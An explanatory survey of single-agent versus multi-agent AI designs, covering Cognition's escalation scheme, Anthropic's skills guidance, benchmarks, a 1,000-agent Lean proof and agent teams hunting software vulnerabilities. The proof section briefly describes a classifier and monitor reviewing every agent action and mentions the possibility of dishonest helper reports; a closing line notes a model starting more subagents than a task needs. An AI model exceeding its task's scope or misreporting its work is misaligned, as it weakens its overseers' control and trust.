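When a small, cheap model asks a stronger one for help, Cognition instead gives the stronger model a copy of the whole conversation, because passing on only part of the context risked leaving out something important. Cognition also encourages the small model to ask broad questions such as "what should I do?", because a narrow question may already rest on a mistake.

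Even with the full record, the stronger model tends to guess what is in an important file if the small model never opened it. Cognition found that the stronger model should instead tell the small one to read the file and ask again. The arrangement worked poorly with Cognition's SWE-1.5 model, which was bad at judging when it needed help. Cognition reports real gains in difficult cases from pairing Claude and GPT models, but the summary gives no figures.

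For jobs that may take a week, Cognition uses a manager agent that divides the work among child agents. This fits the rule about changes only if each child has its own part of the code. Cognition still hasn't worked out what to do when one child discovers something that should change another's work.

### Folding specialists back into one agent

Anthropic began advising some customers to use fewer agents while Cognition was adding more. Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) describes comparisons across several large companies' systems. A single agent with "skills" frequently produced better results than a team of specialists or one agent with a very long prompt, and it often cost less and responded faster.

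A skill is a set of instructions that the agent loads only when a task requires it. The agent can also search for tools only when it needs them. For example, an agent that handles invoices and returns would read the rules on returns only when a customer wanted to send something back. This still restricts what the model reads at any moment, but the same agent keeps the whole conversation with the customer, so it can't be lost in a handoff.

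Anthropic's examples are brief and don't name the customers. One company had about a dozen specialist agents behind its customer service agent. These agents made it hard to keep a consistent tone and added delays that annoyed users. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on the guidance, adds that another customer measured roughly twice the speed after switching to a single agent.

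Many of the problems came from how the companies were organised. Each team had built its own specialist agent, so the system's structure matched the company's organisation chart. Cornelißen reports that, as a result, handoffs lost details, specialists overlapped, and teams added contradictory rules to the same prompt. Each team also tested its own part, but nobody measured the quality of the final answer.

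Anthropic still recommends specialists in three situations:

- A single agent gets measurably worse as its context fills up.
- Several tasks can run in parallel, each in a fresh context that the system can throw away afterwards.
- A single agent struggles to choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions.

The general argument predates this guidance. Neubig made it in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, a post on the blog of the open-source coding agent OpenHands, when GPT-4o was still a recent model. Neubig's example was a system with separate agents to plan a repair, reproduce the fault, locate it, edit the code and verify the result. The verifier might need to search the code to be sure the fault was gone, but it had no search tools. Neubig also warned that summaries passed between agents lose details.

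In a post, Neubig proposed using a single agent with general tools and all the separate prompts joined together. He acknowledged that long prompts cost more and can distract a model, a problem that skills are meant to reduce. He also made exceptions for systems in which one agent has privileged information and systems whose agents represent different people. In both cases, separate agents protect information or interests, and that protection would still be needed with a better model.

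Separate contexts can also make agents repeat work. *The Orchestrator's Tax* describes a programming session with four specialists, two of which worked on the same part of a program. Both had to learn the same architecture, testing conventions and surrounding code before starting. It concludes that the work was split too finely.

### Customer stories and outside tests

Customer stories like Anthropic's can't show how much of an improvement came from removing specialists, because nobody randomly assigned companies to keep or remove them. The companies that rebuilt their systems may have had the worst designs, and a rebuild is also a chance to rewrite the prompts, drop unnecessary tools and switch to a newer model. Companies whose systems got worse would also have less reason to let a supplier write about them.

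Anthropic and Cognition also choose their own tests and sell the products they describe, but their commercial interests don't always favour the same conclusion. Anthropic charges developers by the token, so in the short run it would earn less from a customer that replaced a dozen specialist agents with one cheaper agent.

Outside tests give some support to the October advice. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with the team features built into OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. It tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding benchmark at medium and maximum reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in scores was statistically significant only for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) found gains of about 1 to 5 percentage points at up to 3.8 times the cost, with larger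 gains on hard tasks.

A test on OpenHands itself had a very different result. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng, 2026) describes CAID, which Geng developed with Neubig. A manager works out which parts of a program depend on others, then gives each specialist a subtask and a separate copy of the code. The specialists test their own work, and the manager merges it. CAID beat a single agent by 14.3 percentage points at writing Python libraries from scratch and by 26.7 points at reproducing research papers.

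Giving the single agent more steps didn't close the gap, because the agent repeated itself or broke code that had worked. Performance fell significantly when the specialists all edited the same copy of the code. That is evidence for separating their files, which doesn't require withholding information from them. A manager could give every specialist its own copy of the code and the full project plan.

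These studies may conflict partly because they used different models. Geng used Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax 2.5, which are much less capable than the models in the two later tests. Zhang found that the gain from specialists shrank from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, as single agents checked more of their own work.

### A thousand agents and one proof

Some projects are too large for one agent's context. In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof took a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days and used about 6 billion output tokens. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second attempt with 1,000 agents and no researcher directing them. It took 28.7 hours, used a third as many tokens and produced a proof one-seventh as long.

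One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. Their information was partly private and partly shared:

| Information | Who had it |
| :- | :- |
| An agent's own conversation, files and test results | That agent, on its own virtual machine |
| The 60 statements to prove, with the definitions they use and 47 results already proved | The whole team |
| Instructions, task claims, notes and a log of finished work | The whole team, through a shared database |
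| Plans and accepted proofs | The whole team, through a shared code repository |
| The internet | Nobody |

The lead's job was to divide the problem and assign the parts. The helpers had instructions to expect work from the lead and to check with it if a task was unclear. A helper could look up what the others had finished or ask a question, so it didn't have to rely on its brief alone. No agent had to read everything the team wrote, which came to about 2 billion tokens, or 2 million per agent on average. Copying all of it to every agent would have been impossible.

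In early attempts at the first proof, Anthropic's agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved them to a platform with a shared record that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on and showed which were ready to work on. The second team got only a general-purpose database and had to organise it themselves.

The agents checked their proofs with Lean before submitting them, and a grader checked each submission to the shared repository. The lead therefore didn't need to judge whether a helper's report was honest or correct, as most supervisors must. A mistaken note in the database could waste time, but it couldn't make a false proof pass. In the release review, by contrast, no program can confirm that the lawyer has understood the contract.

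Anthropic was much stricter about what agents could do outside the team. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor later reviewed every action. So the agents could share information widely with one another but had very little access to anything else.

The comparison with the first proof doesn't measure the benefit of the database, because the second team had 47 results from the earlier work, a different model and far more agents. Anthropic calls the project a "toy experiment" and doesn't compare it with a team of the same size that had no shared database.

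### Shared and separate searches for vulnerabilities

A comparison from August 2026 came closer to testing what sharing adds. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each had its own virtual machine, but they shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each finding was new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic also assigned independent agents to particular parts of the code. With Claude Mythos Preview, the results were as follows:

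| | Agents sharing a forum | Independent agents |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per vulnerability | About 102,000 | About 310,000 |
| Found by this group only | 254 | 9 |

The group with the forum seems to have been three times as efficient as the independent agents, but it could search anywhere, while the independent agents had instructions to focus on each project's core directories. About half of the group's findings came from outside those directories. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token within them.

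By a rough calculation, the group still did slightly better. It found vulnerabilities at a fairly constant rate, so it would have found about 32 in the core directories after 6.5 million tokens, compared with the independent agents' 21. That estimate depends on the phrase "roughly half", and Anthropic describes only one run of each method with this model.

Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets, so a company wanting to find as many as possible would have reason to use both methods. The small overlap doesn't show that the forum made the difference, because the agents using it could also choose where to look. They built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of vulnerability. A fairer test would give independent agents the same freedom but no forum.

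Finding vulnerabilities is mostly a reading task, so one agent's mistake doesn't damage another's work. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents write a fantasy game together for 12 hours. With 80 agents, groups running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 sets of changes but merged few of them into the game, often because they conflicted. Groups running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and merged most of their changes.

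All the games were bad, whichever model the agents used. Naming one agent chief executive and telling the rest to take assignments from it made little difference. A forum to talk on and a leader were therefore not enough to produce a coherent game.

### What users can set for each specialist

Current products let users decide in advance some of the information a specialist agent is given. According to Clawdemy's *Summary*, a set of unofficial course notes, a specialist's definition in Claude's developer tools includes its standing instructions, model, skills and list of tools, along with a description that helps the main agent decide when to use it. Codex has a similar feature that lets users write a file for each custom agent with its own instructions and, optionally, a particular model (Willison, 2026).

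In the release case, a developer might use the settings like this:

| Setting | Example for the lawyer |
| :- | :- |
| Standing instructions | "Always check who may open files that contain bank details." |
| Tools | Can open the contract folder but can't send email |
| Skills | A checklist for data protection clauses, loaded when needed |
| Model | One that can read the whole contract at once |

Standing instructions are useful because the specialist gets them even when the supervisor writes a poor brief. With the instruction in the table, the lawyer would look for the clause about named staff without being asked. But the lawyer wouldn't know that the download links need no login unless the supervisor mentioned it or the lawyer could inspect the code. The inherited material can cover only foreseen needs, so the supervisor has to supply the rest in each brief. The main alternative is a fork,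 which inherits the whole conversation.

Schmid's *How Agents Manage Other Agents* describes the simplest and most common pattern, in which the main agent calls a specialist and gets back a single result. The main agent can't send further instructions, check progress or cancel the job early, so a mistake in its original instructions may not become visible until the work is finished.

Developers may also need to limit how often the main agent delegates. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns that the model sometimes starts more specialist agents than a task needs, and advises setting expectations about delegation in the prompt.
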